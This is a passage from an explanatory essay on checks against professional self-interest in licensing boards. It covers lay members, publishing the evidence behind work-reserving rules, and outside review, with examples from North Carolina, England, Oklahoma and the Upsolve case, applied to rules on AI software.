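Lay members are the usual safeguard against professional self-interest, but their number matters. The one consumer representative on North Carolina's dental board could not outvote its six dentists. In England, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, must by law have a lay chair and a lay majority. Lay members may still defer to professionals on technical questions, so they need their own advisers and access to the data.

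A professional body should also publish the evidence behind any rule that reserves work for its members, including who asked for the rule. If North Carolina's board had been required to publish the complaints about teeth whitening, readers could have seen that they were mostly about price. For a rule on AI, the body should publish error rates for the software, professionals and people who get no help. It should also hold its members to the same standard as the software. A board that forbids software to renew prescriptions but lets a doctor approve sixty drafts at once is protecting the doctor's role more than the patient.

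An outside reviewer should then be able to reject the rule. In England, the Legal Services Board must approve most changes to the rules of regulators such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority. In 2015, after the North Carolina ruling, Oklahoma's governor ordered the state's licensing boards to submit certain decisions to the attorney general for review. Reviewers can approve rules without examining them, just as a doctor can sign an insurer's refusals unread, so they should have to publish their reasons and should sometimes reject a rule.

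The reviewer should also ask whether a narrower rule would be enough. In the Upsolve case, even the judge who ruled for New York accepted that the state could have required targeted training instead of a full law licence. A state could similarly permit software to help only with the one-page debt form, after independent lawyers had tested it on old cases. It could also require the software to refer unusual cases to legal aid.
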